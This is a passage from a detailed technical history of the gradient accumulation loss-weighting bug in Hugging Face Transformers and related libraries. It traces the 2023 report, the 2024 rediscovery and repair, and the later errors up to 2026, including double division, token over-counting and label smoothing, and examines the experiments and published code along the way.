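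This design explains why the error arose better than it explains why the error persisted. The Trainer passed the labels to the model, so it could have counted the targets itself, and the first reply to Atry had suggested a similar fix. A fix could also have left other people's code working. The Transformers team member who wrote *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* published a corrected version in October 2024, in which the loss function takes an optional token count and returns the ordinary mean if none is given. The maintainers' 2023 objection was valid against switching everyone to a summed loss, but they did not pursue a fix that kept the mean as the default.

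The number of models made a repair laborious. In the Hacker News discussion of Daniel and Michael Han's post, the user imjonse noted that Transformers deliberately repeats code in each model instead of sharing it, so developers had to apply the fix to every model separately. Even so, Hugging Face shipped its first fix in less than 24 hours, beginning with the most popular models. It is therefore more likely that maintainers in 2023 judged the problem not worth the work than that the work itself stopped them, although no maintainer said so outright.

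Responsibility was also unclear. Hugging Face wrote in 2024 that the bug had been in the library "for some time" because it was mostly a default that users should have changed, which matches the advice given to Atry. But people who used the Trainer without modification had no reason to replace its loss. The team also wrote that it had been "caught by surprise" and credited the initial report to Marie, even though someone had replied on its issue tracker fifteen months earlier that Atry's description was correct. Whoever wrote the 2024 post may not have known about the earlier issue.

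### A test that could not detect the error

The maintainers' confidence in their automated tests was misplaced, at least if the tests in use in 2023 resembled an earlier version of Hugging Face's test file for the Trainer. That version includes a test for accumulation, with a comment stating that half the batch size and two accumulation steps should give the same results. The test works as follows:

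1. The program generates 64 random numbers *x* and sets each target *y* to 2*x* + 3 plus a little noise.
2. The Trainer fits a straight line to these points, using batches of 8, and the program stores the slope and intercept.
3. The Trainer fits the line again from the same starting values, this time using two micro-batches of 4 for every update.
4. The test passes if the two slopes and the two intercepts are almost equal.

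Each example in the test has one number to predict, so each micro-batch has four targets, and the mean of the micro-batch means equals the mean over all targets. The faulty and correct formulas therefore both pass. The test may also have been unable to detect a missing division by two, because the Trainer's default settings include AdamW and gradient clipping, both of which can cancel a constant scale error.

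The same file contains a dataset whose examples vary in length from 1 to 19 numbers, but the developers used it only to check evaluation and prediction. Training on it unchanged would not have exposed the bug. To make batching easy, the developers gave every eight consecutive examples the same length, so splitting one of these groups into two batches of four gives both batches the same number of targets.

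The test code clearly shows what this version could and could not detect. The 2023 tests very likely had the same weakness, because the Trainer was still using the faulty formula and the maintainers said that the tests passed. Accelerate's demonstration and torchtune's original test also had this weakness. In all three cases, the developers chose the simplest data that would exercise the accumulation code, which meant examples of equal size.

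### Habits from other kinds of training

Limozin and colleagues explain the error as a result of code carried over from pretraining. This is convincing for frameworks that began as pretraining software, but less certain for the Transformers Trainer, since no one in issue #24725 mentioned packing or pretraining.

The forum threads suggest that image classification was at least as important a source of the habit. Helpers repeatedly asked about batch normalization, which matters in many image models, but almost never about the number of labels. An image classifier has one label per example, so anyone who learned accumulation from such models could correctly believe that equal numbers of examples were enough. Daniel Han called the supposed equivalence "a common misconception" and traced it to a 2017 paper that, by his account, had shown only that accumulation works on average over many random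 batches. For text, even that average result holds only if the length of a micro-batch is unrelated to its loss or gradient per token.

### What users could see

A trainer with this bug does not crash, and its loss still falls. When the Transformers team member trained SmolLM-135M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, the loss curve for two micro-batches of 4 was close to the curve for batches of 8 but did not match it. The image captioner's first losses differed by only 0.0024. The error showed only when a faulty curve was compared with a correct one, so someone who looked at a single run would have seen nothing unusual.

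Many users could not easily produce the correct curve for comparison because the full batch did not fit in memory. They could compare two ways of splitting the batch, as the captioner's user did, but they would have to suspect a problem first and then do a second run. This explanation is an inference, since no survey shows how often anyone tried, but the fastai participant's remark about articles whose writers had never compared accuracy supports it.

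Users who noticed a difference could easily blame rounding. The Hans describe this as a popular theory, and they confirmed that accumulation does introduce a tiny rounding error. But researchers had tried accumulating the gradients in float32, a 32-bit number format that reduces such errors, and the discrepancy remained. Three people had identified unequal lengths as the problem, by name or by example, in issue #24725 and the captioning thread, but none of them published a comparison of complete training runs. The maintainers therefore had to weigh a passing test against an arithmetical argument that came with no evidence of how much the problem mattered.

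## How it was rediscovered and measured in October 2024

On 4 October 2024, Benjamin Marie provided the missing comparison of complete training runs, but he could not explain why their results differed. Within two weeks, Daniel and Michael Han had found the cause and Hugging Face had changed the Trainer, though the people involved still disagreed about how much harm the bug had done.

### Benjamin Marie's report

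Marie opened issue #2175 on TRL's GitHub page, titled "Gradient accumulation yields worse results than the equivalent batch size". He had fine-tuned two small models, SmolLM-135M and Llama 3.2 1B, each once with 32 examples processed at a time and once with one example at a time and 32 accumulation steps. He used the same random seed throughout and expected similar results, but the accumulated runs were much worse. He saw the same problem with a third model, Qwen2, and linked to a notebook for repeating the runs. He also asked whether he had misunderstood something. The maintainers labelled the issue as a question that needed more information.

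Marie's comparison was close to the worst case for the faulty formula, because each micro-batch held only one text. The gap is approximately proportional to 1/b − 1/N, where b is the number of examples in each micro-batch and N is the total number of examples. His split gives 1 − 1/32, or 0.97. Splitting the same 32 examples into four groups of eight gives 0.09, about a tenth as much, so a user who tried that split might have dismissed the difference as noise.

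The faulty trainer also used the mean of means for the loss it displayed, so the two curves came from different formulas. Those formulas can give different losses for the same model, so the higher training curves do not prove that the accumulated runs produced worse models. A fair comparison would evaluate both finished models on the same unseen text with the same formula. The same reservation applies to the training curves the Hans published next.

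### Unsloth's diagnosis as an experiment

Daniel and Michael Han first reproduced the problem. They kept the effective batch at 16 examples and split it five ways: one pass of 16, two of 8, four of 4, eight of 2 and sixteen of 1. The training loss rose with the number of accumulation steps.

This order matched the expected effect of the weighting error. By the same approximation, if short texts have a higher loss per token, the gaps for 2, 4, 8 and 16 accumulation steps should be roughly in the ratio 1 : 3 : 7 : 15. But the order also fitted the rounding theory, because a program that adds sixteen gradients rounds more often than one that adds two. The float32 trials had already provided evidence against that theory.

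The Hans then tested the loss calculation directly by removing the denominator, so the program trained on the sum of the token losses. Every token then had a weight of 1 regardless of how the program split the batch, and all the training curves coincided.

This result ruled out rounding during accumulation as the cause of the original gap. The program was still adding up gradients from separate passes, so rounding would have kept the curves apart. The comparison was valid even though the scale of a summed loss changes, because the same 16 texts give the same total however a program divides them.

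The Hans then restored the denominator in a different form, by counting the trained tokens in the whole effective batch beforehand, and the curves matched again. These two tests are much better evidence than the same post's proof that the faulty loss is always higher, because the proof depends on an assumption that real data may not satisfy.

The brothers said the problem "negatively impacts everyone's training, pre-training & finetuning runs". This claim was too broad, because their experiments were fine-tuning runs and most pretraining runs avoid the problem because they use packing. But their warning about multi-GPU training was sound.

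At first, Unsloth's users had to apply the correction themselves by replacing the usual training command with a new function, `unsloth_train`. Unsloth's release notes, *October 2024* (2024), gave this instruction and marked the old command as faulty when used with gradient accumulation.

### The distances between LoRA weights

The Hans recognized that the loss curves could differ even if the resulting models did not. They therefore trained a LoRA adapter with each split and compared its weights with those of the adapter from the full-batch run. They measured the difference by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

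They attributed a distance of 0.0068 between the weights to rounding, which no change to the loss formula can remove. With the faulty loss, the distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased, reaching about four times the amount they attributed to rounding. This showed that the bug changed the trained weights as well as the displayed loss.

The distances give little indication of how differently the adapters would behave, partly because the L2 norm combines the differences in all the weights into a single number. In an adapter with ten million weights, a difference of 0.000009 in every weight gives a total distance of about 0.0286, and so does a difference of 0.0286 in a single weight. To judge whether the distance is large, a reader would also need to know how far training moved the adapter from its starting point. A discrepancy of 0.0286 is about a tenth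 of the whole change if training moved the adapter by 0.3, but about a thousandth if training moved it by 30.

LoRA adds a further complication, because an adapter stores the change to each part of the model as two matrices that are multiplied together, and different pairs can have the same product. If each matrix were a single number, 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 would both give 6, although the pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) are a distance of 1.41 apart. Two adapters with different weights can therefore change the model identically. Runs that start from the same weights and use the same data are unlikely to differ only in this way, but the distance between their adapters still doesn't directly measure how much the models' outputs differ.

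A useful baseline would be the distance between the adapters from two correct runs that differ only in the order of the training data. If that distance were also about 0.03, the bug would have moved the weights no further than reshuffling the data does. That would not make the bug harmless, because the faulty formula consistently gives extra weight to tokens in short texts, which reshuffling does not do.

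The Hans reported that their fix reduced the L2 error by "over a magnitude", meaning more than tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A tenth of 0.0286 is 0.0029, well below the 0.0068 that they attributed to rounding, and correcting the loss should not reduce rounding error. Daniel Han, posting on Reddit as danielhanchen (2024), later gave the difference before the fix as about 0.03. An archived copy of the post gives the difference afterwards as "0005 ish", with no decimal point. If he meant 0.005, the reduction was about sixfold and the remaining difference was close to the rounding figure. If he meant 0.0005, the reduction was about sixtyfold and 0.0068 cannot have been the minimum. The fix brought the adapters much closer together in either case, but the exact reduction is unclear from the published figures.

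AINews' *not much happened today* (2024), a newsletter that used a language model to summarize online discussions, reported that Unsloth's fix had improved accuracy by more than ten times. The Hans' post contains no accuracy measurement. The claim probably came from the tenfold reduction in L2 error, which measures the difference between two adapters' weights.

### Hugging Face's explanation

On 16 October, Hugging Face promised that the Trainer would behave correctly by the next day for users who installed the development version.

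The company gave two explanations that do not fit together well. In the first, it criticised its own design, saying that a simple interface whose behaviour changes with the use case was "not a well-thought out API". In the second, it put more of the responsibility on users, saying they should have replaced the default loss themselves, although it added that "when defaults become non-intuitive, they are bound to be changed".

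The first explanation is more convincing. Replacing the loss function alone would not have fixed the Trainer, because its loop also had to count the targets in the whole effective batch. Hugging Face's repair changed both the models' loss functions and the Trainer. Calling the default non-intuitive also understates the problem, since the company had promised in its own guides that gradient accumulation was equivalent to full-batch training.

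### Was full fine-tuning affected?

On 17 October, Zachary Mueller of the Transformers team commented on his own proposed change to the Trainer that full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, did "NOT SEEM TO BE IMPACTED BY THIS (when padding)" (muellerzr, 2024). He had compared a batch of 32 with four micro-batches of 8, before and after the fix. He wrote that he was still investigating the effect on TRL, but that things were "not as bad as they may seem".

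Four days later, Daniel Han reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After training LoRA adapters on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, he reported a "significant penalty" for using gradient accumulation. He wrote that the problem was much worse than he had first expected.

The bug affects both full fine-tuning and LoRA, although the two statements appear to imply that full fine-tuning is safe. The faulty formula assigns the wrong weights to tokens before the program calculates any gradients, so it distorts the gradients in both methods. The methods may respond differently to the same distortion, for instance because developers often use a higher learning rate for LoRA. Measuring such a difference would require training with both methods on the same data with the same splits.

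A simpler explanation is that Mueller tested a setup where the bug should have had little effect. He used the same effective batch size as Marie, but with micro-batches of 8, the expected gap was only about a tenth as large. Finding almost no difference at 8 examples per pass is therefore compatible with a large difference at 1. People who fine-tune on a single small GPU often have to use micro-batches of one or two examples, so Mueller's result was least relevant to the users who depended most on accumulation.

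The choice of data probably also mattered. WikiText stores articles line by line, so a heading of a few words and a paragraph of several hundred are separate rows. If Han treated each row as an example and used micro-batches of one, a heading had as much influence on an update as a long paragraph. Few instruction datasets mix lengths this way, so the size of the penalty may differ on other data.

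Despite Mueller's qualification "when padding", padding does not protect against the bug, because padded positions are not targets and the target counts stay as unequal as before. Padding would equalize the counts only if a program failed to mask it, and the model would then learn to predict padding.

### Mueller's reproduction

Mueller published a fuller test on 29 October in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, and included the code so that readers could repeat it. He trained all the weights of SmolLM-135M on the first 800 rows of WikiText-2, discarding the empty ones, which left between 500 and 600. He used AdamW with a constant learning rate and trained for three epochs.

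The baseline processed 8 rows per update, the most that fitted on Mueller's 24 GB GPU. The second run used two micro-batches of 4. He fixed the random seed and did not shuffle the data, so both runs used the same 8 rows for each update. With the ordinary mean loss, the runs produced the slightly different curves already described. He then repeated both runs with a loss function that divides by the token count for the whole effective batch, and the two losses agreed to about five decimal places.

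This result is consistent with his comment of 17 October. By the same approximation, splitting 8 rows into two groups of 4 gives an expected gap of 0.125, compared with 0.09 for his earlier test and 0.97 for Marie's. Both of Mueller's tests used mild splits and found small differences. He judged the earlier one by whether training had visibly suffered, and the later one by whether two supposedly equivalent settings gave the same numbers.

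### The double shift in the printed code

Mueller's reproduction has a separate bug that shifts the labels twice. The code makes the necessary shift when it prepares a batch, by removing the first token from the labels and the last token from the inputs. The loss function then shifts them again by discarding the first label and the last output.

For the text "The cat sat on the mat", the first shift correctly pairs the output after "The" with "cat". The second shift pairs it with "sat", so the code trains the model to predict the token two positions ahead.

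This mistake doesn't invalidate the comparison of loss formulas, because both runs have the same wrong labels and a mean of means gives tokens unequal weights whatever the labels are. The agreement to five decimal places is still good evidence that dividing by a shared count makes the two ways of splitting a batch equivalent.

Neither the height of the loss curves nor the distance between them shows what the bug would do in ordinary fine-tuning. SmolLM had learned in pretraining to predict the next token, so its loss on the altered task should start unusually high, and much of the training would go into learning to skip a word. The gap between the faulty and correct formulas depends on how the loss per token varies with the number of targets, and that relationship may be different for the altered task.

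The second shift also makes the new denominator slightly too large, because the program counts the labels before the loss function discards the first one in each row. If 8 rows contain 100 tokens each, the program counts 8 × 99 = 792 labels, but the loss uses only 8 × 98 = 784, so the result is about 1% too low. The error is the same in both repeated runs because each update contains the same 8 rows. The error would have appeared if Mueller had compared the corrected accumulated run with his original baseline, in which PyTorch divided by the number of labels it used. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, the Trainer leaves the first position out of the count for this kind of model.

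Readers who copy the faulty version of the loop for their own comparison are safer using two accumulation steps. Its update condition works for two, but with four the loop updates the weights after the second, third and fourth micro-batches instead of only after the fourth.

Mueller also ran a test on eight GPUs to see whether they need to share their token counts. Sharing makes the result exact but requires extra communication. Mueller found that the results were extremely close even without sharing, and left the choice to the user. Such close results are plausible because he used much larger batches in this test, and the total number of targets varies proportionally less between large groups of texts.

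The printed script for the eight-GPU test has a more serious fault than the double shift. To save time, multi-GPU programs often wait until the last micro-batch of each update to exchange gradients. The script reverses this condition and switches the exchange off for the last micro-batch. With only one micro-batch per update, the GPUs never exchange gradients at all, and the eight copies of the model diverge. If Mueller ran the script as printed, his eight-GPU curves are not reliable evidence about how much the shared count matters. The single-GPU comparison does not use this part of the code.

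## The repair in Transformers and the errors that followed it, 2024 to 2026

The October 2024 repair had to connect two parts of Transformers that had previously worked separately. The Trainer had to count the targets in the whole effective batch, and the loss function inside each model had to divide by that count. The new formula was correct, but over the next 20 months users and developers found at least six further errors in how the library and its extensions applied it. In most of them, one part of the code divided the loss without accounting for what another part had done.

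### The repaired algorithm

The old loop trained on each micro-batch as soon as it had fetched it, so it could not know the total number of targets until the update was almost over. The repaired loop, which *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* prints in full, fetches all the micro-batches for an update first:

```
for each update:
    fetch the next K micro-batches, or as many as remain in the epoch
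    N = number of labels other than -100 in all of them
    for each micro-batch:
        S = sum of the losses on its target tokens
        run the backward pass on S / N   (adds to the stored gradients)
    update the weights
    set the stored gradients to zero
```

In the earlier example, two texts with 10 and 100 targets have summed losses of 30 and 200, and each text is in its own micro-batch. The program first computes N, which is 110. The first backward pass then uses a loss of 30/110, or 0.27, and the second uses 200/110, or 1.82. These add up to 2.09, the correct loss. The division by N replaces the loop's division by the number of micro-batches.

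A program could also accumulate the gradient of the summed loss and leave the counting until the end, dividing the stored gradients by N just before the update, much as Kerem Turgutlu proposed for fastai in 2018. Counting first keeps the gradients at their normal size throughout, which matters when a program stores them in a 16-bit format that cannot hold very large numbers.

The loss function receives the count through an optional argument, `num_items_in_batch`, and uses the ordinary mean if the caller doesn't supply it. The code in Hugging Face's 16 October announcement of the repair lacked this fallback. It always divided by the count, so it stopped with an error when no count was supplied.

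Fetching in advance uses more memory, because the program must hold the inputs of K micro-batches instead of one. For text, the increase is trivial. The token IDs for 32 rows of 2,048 tokens take up about half a megabyte at 8 bytes each, and the labels take up the same amount, while the activations for such a batch can fill a GPU. The increase is larger for models that also take images as input.

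### Counting targets on several devices

In data-parallel training, each device processes only its own share of the batch, so the loop above would give each device a different N. In the distributed version in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, the devices first exchange their counts, and each uses the total as N. Each device then multiplies its loss by the number of devices, D, before the backward pass.

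The multiplication is necessary because PyTorch averages the gradients across devices, which divides their sum by D. If one GPU processes the 10-target text and another the 100-target text, a shared N of 110 gives losses of 0.27 and 1.82. Their average is 1.05, half the correct loss of 2.09. Doubling both losses before averaging them gives the correct value.

According to *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, exchanging the counts raises the number of communications between GPUs from one to two, which can slow training if it happens at every accumulation step. The printed script exchanges them only once per update. Each device sends one number, whereas the exchange of gradients involves one number for every trained weight, or about 135 million in full fine-tuning of SmolLM-135M. Most of the delay therefore probably comes from waiting, since no device can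 start training until the slowest one has loaded and counted its data.

The first repair left this step out. In *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*, a user called sbwww pointed out that the Trainer now averaged correctly over the micro-batches on each GPU but still took a plain average across GPUs. With two GPUs and one micro-batch on each, the repair therefore changed nothing, and the loss for the two texts would still have been 2.50. The user proposed adding up the counts from all the GPUs and linked to code that already did so in fairseq, an older library from Facebook's researchers.

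### Two places that can divide the loss

The Trainer passes the loss to the Accelerate library, which divides it by the number of accumulation steps, K, and runs the backward pass. This conventional division was appropriate as long as the models returned means, but after the repair it would have been a second division. The developers did not change Accelerate, which other training loops also use. Instead, they made the Trainer multiply the loss by K immediately before passing it on, to cancel the division.

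The result now depends on what the loss function divides by and on whether the Trainer and Accelerate together still divide by K. The table gives the outcome of each combination, with the loss for the 10-target and 100-target texts (K = 2) in parentheses.

| Loss returned for each micro-batch | No division by K | Division by K |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss divided by all targets in the effective batch | Correct loss (2.09) | K times too small (1.05) |
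| Mean over the micro-batch's own targets | K times the mean of means (5.00) | Mean of means, the original error (2.50) |

The Trainer must distinguish between the two kinds of loss, but it cannot do so from the loss itself because both are single numbers. Instead, it checks a model setting named `accepts_loss_kwargs`, which specifies whether the model uses the count. If the setting is absent, the Trainer checks whether the model's forward function accepts arbitrary extra arguments (`**kwargs` in Python), and if so assumes that the model uses the count.

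The forum thread *Model_accepts_loss_kwargs detection based on `**kwargs` is too permissive* points out that this assumption can be wrong. A function with `**kwargs` accepts any named argument, including ones it ignores. If a model accepts the count but returns an ordinary mean, neither the model nor the trainer divides by K, and the gradient is K times too large.

The developers could have avoided the ambiguity by having every loss function return a sum and letting only the Trainer divide, but the maintainers had rejected that breaking change in 2023. Making the count optional kept existing code working but made the Trainer's behaviour depend on whether and how each model uses it.

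### From the promised day to the finished repair

Hugging Face divided the work between two pull requests (proposed code changes) and opened both on 16 October 2024. In #34191, ArthurZucker (2024) reworked the loss functions inside the models. Zachary Mueller (muellerzr) described his #34198 as the other half of the fix. It added the advance fetching and the count to the Trainer, cancelled Accelerate's division, and let users supply their own loss function. Mueller merged it on the evening of 17 October.

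Hugging Face thus roughly kept its promise that the Trainer would behave correctly "by tomorrow" for people who used one GPU, a popular model and the development version. Most people install numbered releases, and the first to contain the repair was 4.46.0, released on about 24 October. Its release notes, reproduced in *pypi transformers 4.46.0*, list #34191, #34198 and a third change, #34283, which was meant to extend the repair to all models.

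The repair did not reach all of the models. On 2 November, a contributor submitted a change to make the forward function of Mistral, a widely used family of models, use the count, which it had not done until then. Liger Kernel, LinkedIn's collection of faster GPU routines, needed its own repair because it replaces a model's forward function, including the loss calculation. Its developers adapted the Llama version on 31 October and other models on 5 November.

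Version 4.46.2, released in early November, added an option to share counts across devices. Hugging Face introduced the release with the words "Mostly had to finish the gradient accumulation !" Users with several GPUs had waited about three weeks for exact results, and they got them only if they switched the option on. By the middle of 2026, sharing the counts had become the default.

In about a day, Hugging Face redesigned an interface used by dozens of model classes, a separate library and many outside projects. This speed led to mistakes, and releases over the next two months contained corrections. For instance, the new loss arguments broke a tool for analysing model code, which release 4.46.1 repaired. But waiting would have left every user with the weighting error for longer, and the company had told users of the development version what to expect. A slower release would have been better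 mainly for people whose models did not yet support the count, because some of them kept the weighting error and also got a scale error.

### Losses multiplied by the number of steps

Those people noticed the problem quickly because the new error was visible in a single run. On 28 October, the user taehyunzzz asked under ArthurZucker's pull request about "the loss becoming huge" and identified the line that multiplied it by the number of accumulation steps. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of 4.46.1 asked why the same line multiplied the loss by K when the Trainer later divided the reported value by K. The reason was that Accelerate, a separate library, also divides the loss. Mueller explained this to taehyunzzz and added that Accelerate had always worked this way.

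His answer explains the multiplication but not the huge loss, since the operations should cancel. The most likely cause is the lower left cell of the table, a model or custom loss function that still returned ordinary means. Suppose there are eight micro-batches, each with a mean loss of 2.0:

1. The Trainer multiplies each loss by 8, which gives 16.
2. Accelerate divides it by 8 again, so each backward pass uses the full 2.0 instead of an eighth of it.
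3. For the display, the Trainer divides the 16 by 8 and adds up the results from the eight micro-batches, so the user sees a loss of 16 instead of 2.

If this explanation is right, the displayed loss reflected a real error, because the gradient was also eight times too large. After upgrading to the development version of 4.47, the forum user found that the loss no longer grew with the number of steps. The upgrade also cut the training time from 14 hours to 5, which a change in the loss formula cannot explain.

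taehyunzzz asked whether dividing the learning rate by the number of accumulation steps would restore the original behaviour. With plain gradient descent it would have corrected the scale. With AdamW it would have done harm, because the optimizer already cancels a constant factor in the gradient, and the lower learning rate would have made every update eight times too small.

The same user then wrongly concluded from Mueller's answer that, because Accelerate had always divided the loss, earlier versions must have trained on only a fraction of it. Those versions added up K means, so they needed the division to get the average.

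### The corrections of December 2024

Hugging Face published another patch release, 4.47.1, in December 2024, and wrote that it had waited a little to make sure the release was stable. The first item in the release notes is "Fix GA loss bugs and add unit test", where GA stands for gradient accumulation.

The second item concerned an error that could not have damaged a model, because it stopped training with an error message. The function that counted the targets was supposed to return an ordinary integer, but it returned a tensor, PyTorch's container for numbers, holding a single number. A tensor is stored on a particular device. *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer* explains that with several GPUs, the count could be on a different device from the loss, and PyTorch then could not divide one by the other.

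Mueller's pull request in October had already included a unit test, and Daniel Han had corrected a denominator in that test during the review. In the same review, ArthurZucker had suggested a regression test on gradient norms, to check that the overall size of the gradient stays the same after future code changes. Such a test is poor at detecting wrong token weights but good at detecting a missing or repeated division, which multiplies or divides the norm by K. To catch the later faults, though, it would have had to cover each of the Trainer's several ways of calculating the loss.

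### Too small a gradient at the end of an epoch

The number of micro-batches in an epoch is often not a multiple of K. If a dataset fills 1,003 micro-batches and each update uses 8, the last update of the epoch has only 3. The loop with the token count handles this correctly because N covers only the micro-batches fetched. But when a model could not use the token count, the Trainer still divided by the configured number of steps, which in this example is 8 rather than 3.

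In the example, the program would divide each of the three losses by 8 instead of 3, so the gradient would be 3/8 of its proper size. In July 2025, hutaiHang (2025) proposed a fix that counts the micro-batches actually in each update and divides by that number.

This error did little damage because it affected at most one update per epoch, and Adam's running averages soften a single unusual gradient. With Adam's usual settings and an otherwise constant gradient, an update with 3/8 of the normal gradient is about 6% smaller than the others. The effect is greatest in very short runs. With 8 accumulation steps, a dataset of 11 micro-batches has two updates per epoch, and one of them would have the wrong scale.

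### Who divides when users supply the loss

The October 2024 repair was partly meant to let users pass their own loss function to the Trainer, so that they would not have to wait for Hugging Face to fix any other mistake they found. Users who did this became responsible for dividing the loss correctly, and many did not know what the Trainer required.

In 2025, the user jiosephlee asked in *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation* whether a custom function should divide by `num_items_in_batch`, which the user took to mean the batch size times the number of accumulation steps. That product is the number of examples, but `num_items_in_batch` is the number of target tokens, which may be hundreds of times larger. "Items in batch" could mean either, and Mueller had asked his reviewers in October 2024 whether they could think of a better name. The user also asked whether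 the problem with the last update of an epoch remained and whether using several GPUs changed anything.

Hugging Face's current documentation is inconsistent about whether the Trainer normalizes the loss from a user-supplied function. *Trainer features* states that the Trainer skips its own normalization whenever a user supplies a loss function, so that function must do all the dividing. The company's page on gradient accumulation states that the Trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps if the function leaves out `num_items_in_batch`.

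The Trainer's code in mid-2026 matched the description in *Trainer features*, dividing by the number of steps only if the user had not supplied a loss function. Someone who relied on the other page and returned an ordinary mean would have got a gradient K times too large, as in the lower left cell of the table. The example functions on both pages are safe to copy because they sum the token losses and divide by the count themselves.

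Programmers who write their own version of the Trainer face the same difficulty. In January 2026, a contributor proposed a setting, `_loss_is_scaled_for_ga`, that they could use to indicate that their trainer had already scaled its loss for gradient accumulation. Hugging Face's list of pull requests showed the proposal as still open in early February. An explicit setting is more reliable than guessing from the arguments a function accepts, provided that the people who write trainers know they have to set it.

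### Double division for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3

Explicit declarations can also cause errors when other software modifies the model. Unsloth modifies Transformers at runtime, and its modified models divide the loss by the token count. Transformers 4.57 used `accepts_loss_kwargs` to mark Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, two model families that read both images and text, as not using the count. The Trainer therefore also divided the loss by the number of accumulation steps, although Unsloth's division was the only one needed.

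The reported loss was therefore K times too small, as in the upper right cell of the table. With eight accumulation steps, a true loss of 2.0 would have appeared as 0.25. *fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation* (mmathew23, 2025) described the cause and supplied a correction, which Daniel Han merged on 15 November 2025. In a notebook attached to the change, the training and evaluation losses agree after the correction. Comparing the two is a good way to find this fault, because evaluation does not involve accumulation, so its loss is not divided by K.

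The error probably did less harm to the trained models than the displayed loss suggests, because the tokens had the right relative weights and AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The main exception is gradient clipping, which gave the affected runs much weaker protection against unusual batches. If the threshold is 1 and an unusual batch produces a gradient with a norm of 4, the program should scale the norm down to 1. With eight accumulation steps, the second division would have already reduced the norm to 0.5, so the program would not have clipped it.

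Users who trained the same two models without Unsloth avoided the double division but should still have had the original bug. A model that does not use the count returns the mean over each micro-batch, and dividing by K then gives the mean of means. This follows from how the Trainer chooses its divisor, although nobody appears to have measured the effect on these models. Dividing by the number of steps as a fallback gives the loss a sensible size, but it cannot restore the correct weighting once each micro-batch has been averaged separately.

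Unsloth's correction makes the Trainer ignore the models' declaration. It reads the source code of two Trainer functions as text, replaces certain passages and runs the edited version. This lets Unsloth support many versions of Transformers without maintaining a copy of the Trainer, but it works only if it finds the expected passages, which Hugging Face may rewrite in any release.

In May 2026, Daniel Han added a test to guard against a repeat. According to its description, the test applies Unsloth's gradient accumulation patch to an unmodified Trainer and checks that the patch runs without an error and that applying it twice does no harm. This would catch a patch that no longer fits the Trainer's code. But the description does not mention training a model and comparing losses, so a patch that ran without an error but left the loss eight times too small could still pass.

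### One target too many in each sequence

The next fault was in the count of target tokens. The first token of a text is never a target, and the loss function leaves it out when it shifts the labels. But the Trainer counts the targets elsewhere in the code, before the shift, so it has to leave out the first label separately.

Mueller's draft of October 2024 did leave it out. A reviewer then asked whether this was valid for every kind of model, and another answered that it worked for models that predict the next token but not for others. A model that fills in masked words, for example, can have a target in the first position. At some point the developers must have dropped the exclusion, because in late May 2026 they had to restore it in a change called *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*. (A causal language model, or causal LM, is one that predicts each token from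 the earlier ones.)

The error was larger for shorter texts. The 11-token and 101-token texts have 110 targets, but the faulty code counted 112 and made the loss 1.8% too low. The loss would have been 10% too low for texts of 10 tokens and 0.1% too low for texts of 1,000 tokens. There was no error if the developer had masked the prompts, because the first token then already had the ignored label. Since every token in an update had the same divisor, the error changed only the scale of the loss, and Adam would have cancelled nearly all of its effect.

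Comparing accumulated training with full-batch training could not have revealed this fault. Splitting 32 texts differently does not change the number of texts, so the count is too high by 32 in every case and the runs match. The error appears only in a comparison with an independent calculation, such as PyTorch's mean over the targets. The commit also repaired an existing test, `test_train_and_predict_loss_parity`, whose name suggests that it makes such a comparison.

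The corrected Trainer excludes the first position only if the model uses the next-token loss. An earlier version of the change recognized such models by the name of their loss type, which missed at least one. After a review, the developers made the code look up the loss function itself. If the program that prepares the data has already shifted the labels, the Trainer counts the shifted labels instead. The developers added tests for all these cases and listed Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, as a co-author of the change.

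### Label smoothing

In June 2026, a user reported in issue #46731 that gradient accumulation still gave the wrong result when combined with label smoothing, a technique that discourages a model from becoming overconfident. With a smoothing factor of 0.1, the training target assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the correct token, instead of 1, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary.

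The Trainer calculates this loss in its own `LabelSmoother` component instead of using the model's loss function. The October 2024 repair did not change `LabelSmoother`, which still returned the mean over each micro-batch. But the Trainer did not divide the loss by the number of steps if the model could use the token count, so the division was never done. The fault may therefore date from the October 2024 repair.

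To demonstrate it, the user trained a tiny version of the language model Qwen2 on short passages from WikiText with a smoothing factor of 0.1, once with eight passages at a time and once with eight micro-batches of one. Gradient clipping was off, so nothing hid the difference in scale. The gradient norms for the first three updates were:

| Update | One pass of 8 | Eight micro-batches of 1 | Ratio |
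|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3281 | 2.9545 | 9.01 |
| 2 | 0.3209 | 3.0083 | 9.37 |
| 3 | 0.3021 | 2.6038 | 8.62 |

When the user switched label smoothing off, the ratio was about 1, so the fault was in the smoothing code and not in accumulation generally.

A missing division by 8 should make the gradient eight times too large, but the ratio at the first update was 9.01. Both runs began with the same weights, so differences in earlier training cannot account for the remaining 13%. The old weighting error probably does, because the faulty gradient is eight times the mean of means and WikiText's short headings make the target counts uneven. The user had cut every passage to at most 16 tokens, so the weighting error could be larger in ordinary training, where lengths vary more.

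With AdamW and no clipping, the factor of eight would mostly cancel, but the wrong weights would remain. With clipping, part of the scale error would remain too. A threshold of 1 would reduce the first norm from 2.95 to 1 but leave the correct gradient's norm at 0.33, so the clipped gradient would still be three times too large.

The user's proposed fix passes the token count to `LabelSmoother`, which divides by it. With this change, the accumulated run produced the same three norms as the full-batch run to four decimal places. The user also wrote a test that failed with the old code and passed with the new.

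It is unclear whether any released version of Transformers contains the correction. The user found the fault in a development version of 5.13, and by 6 November 2026 the library had reached 5.22.2. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists two changes for 5.22.2, neither related to label smoothing, but any release in between could have included the fix. The demonstration needs only three updates of a tiny model on an ordinary processor, so anyone who combines label smoothing with gradient accumulation can run it in a few minutes to check their own version.

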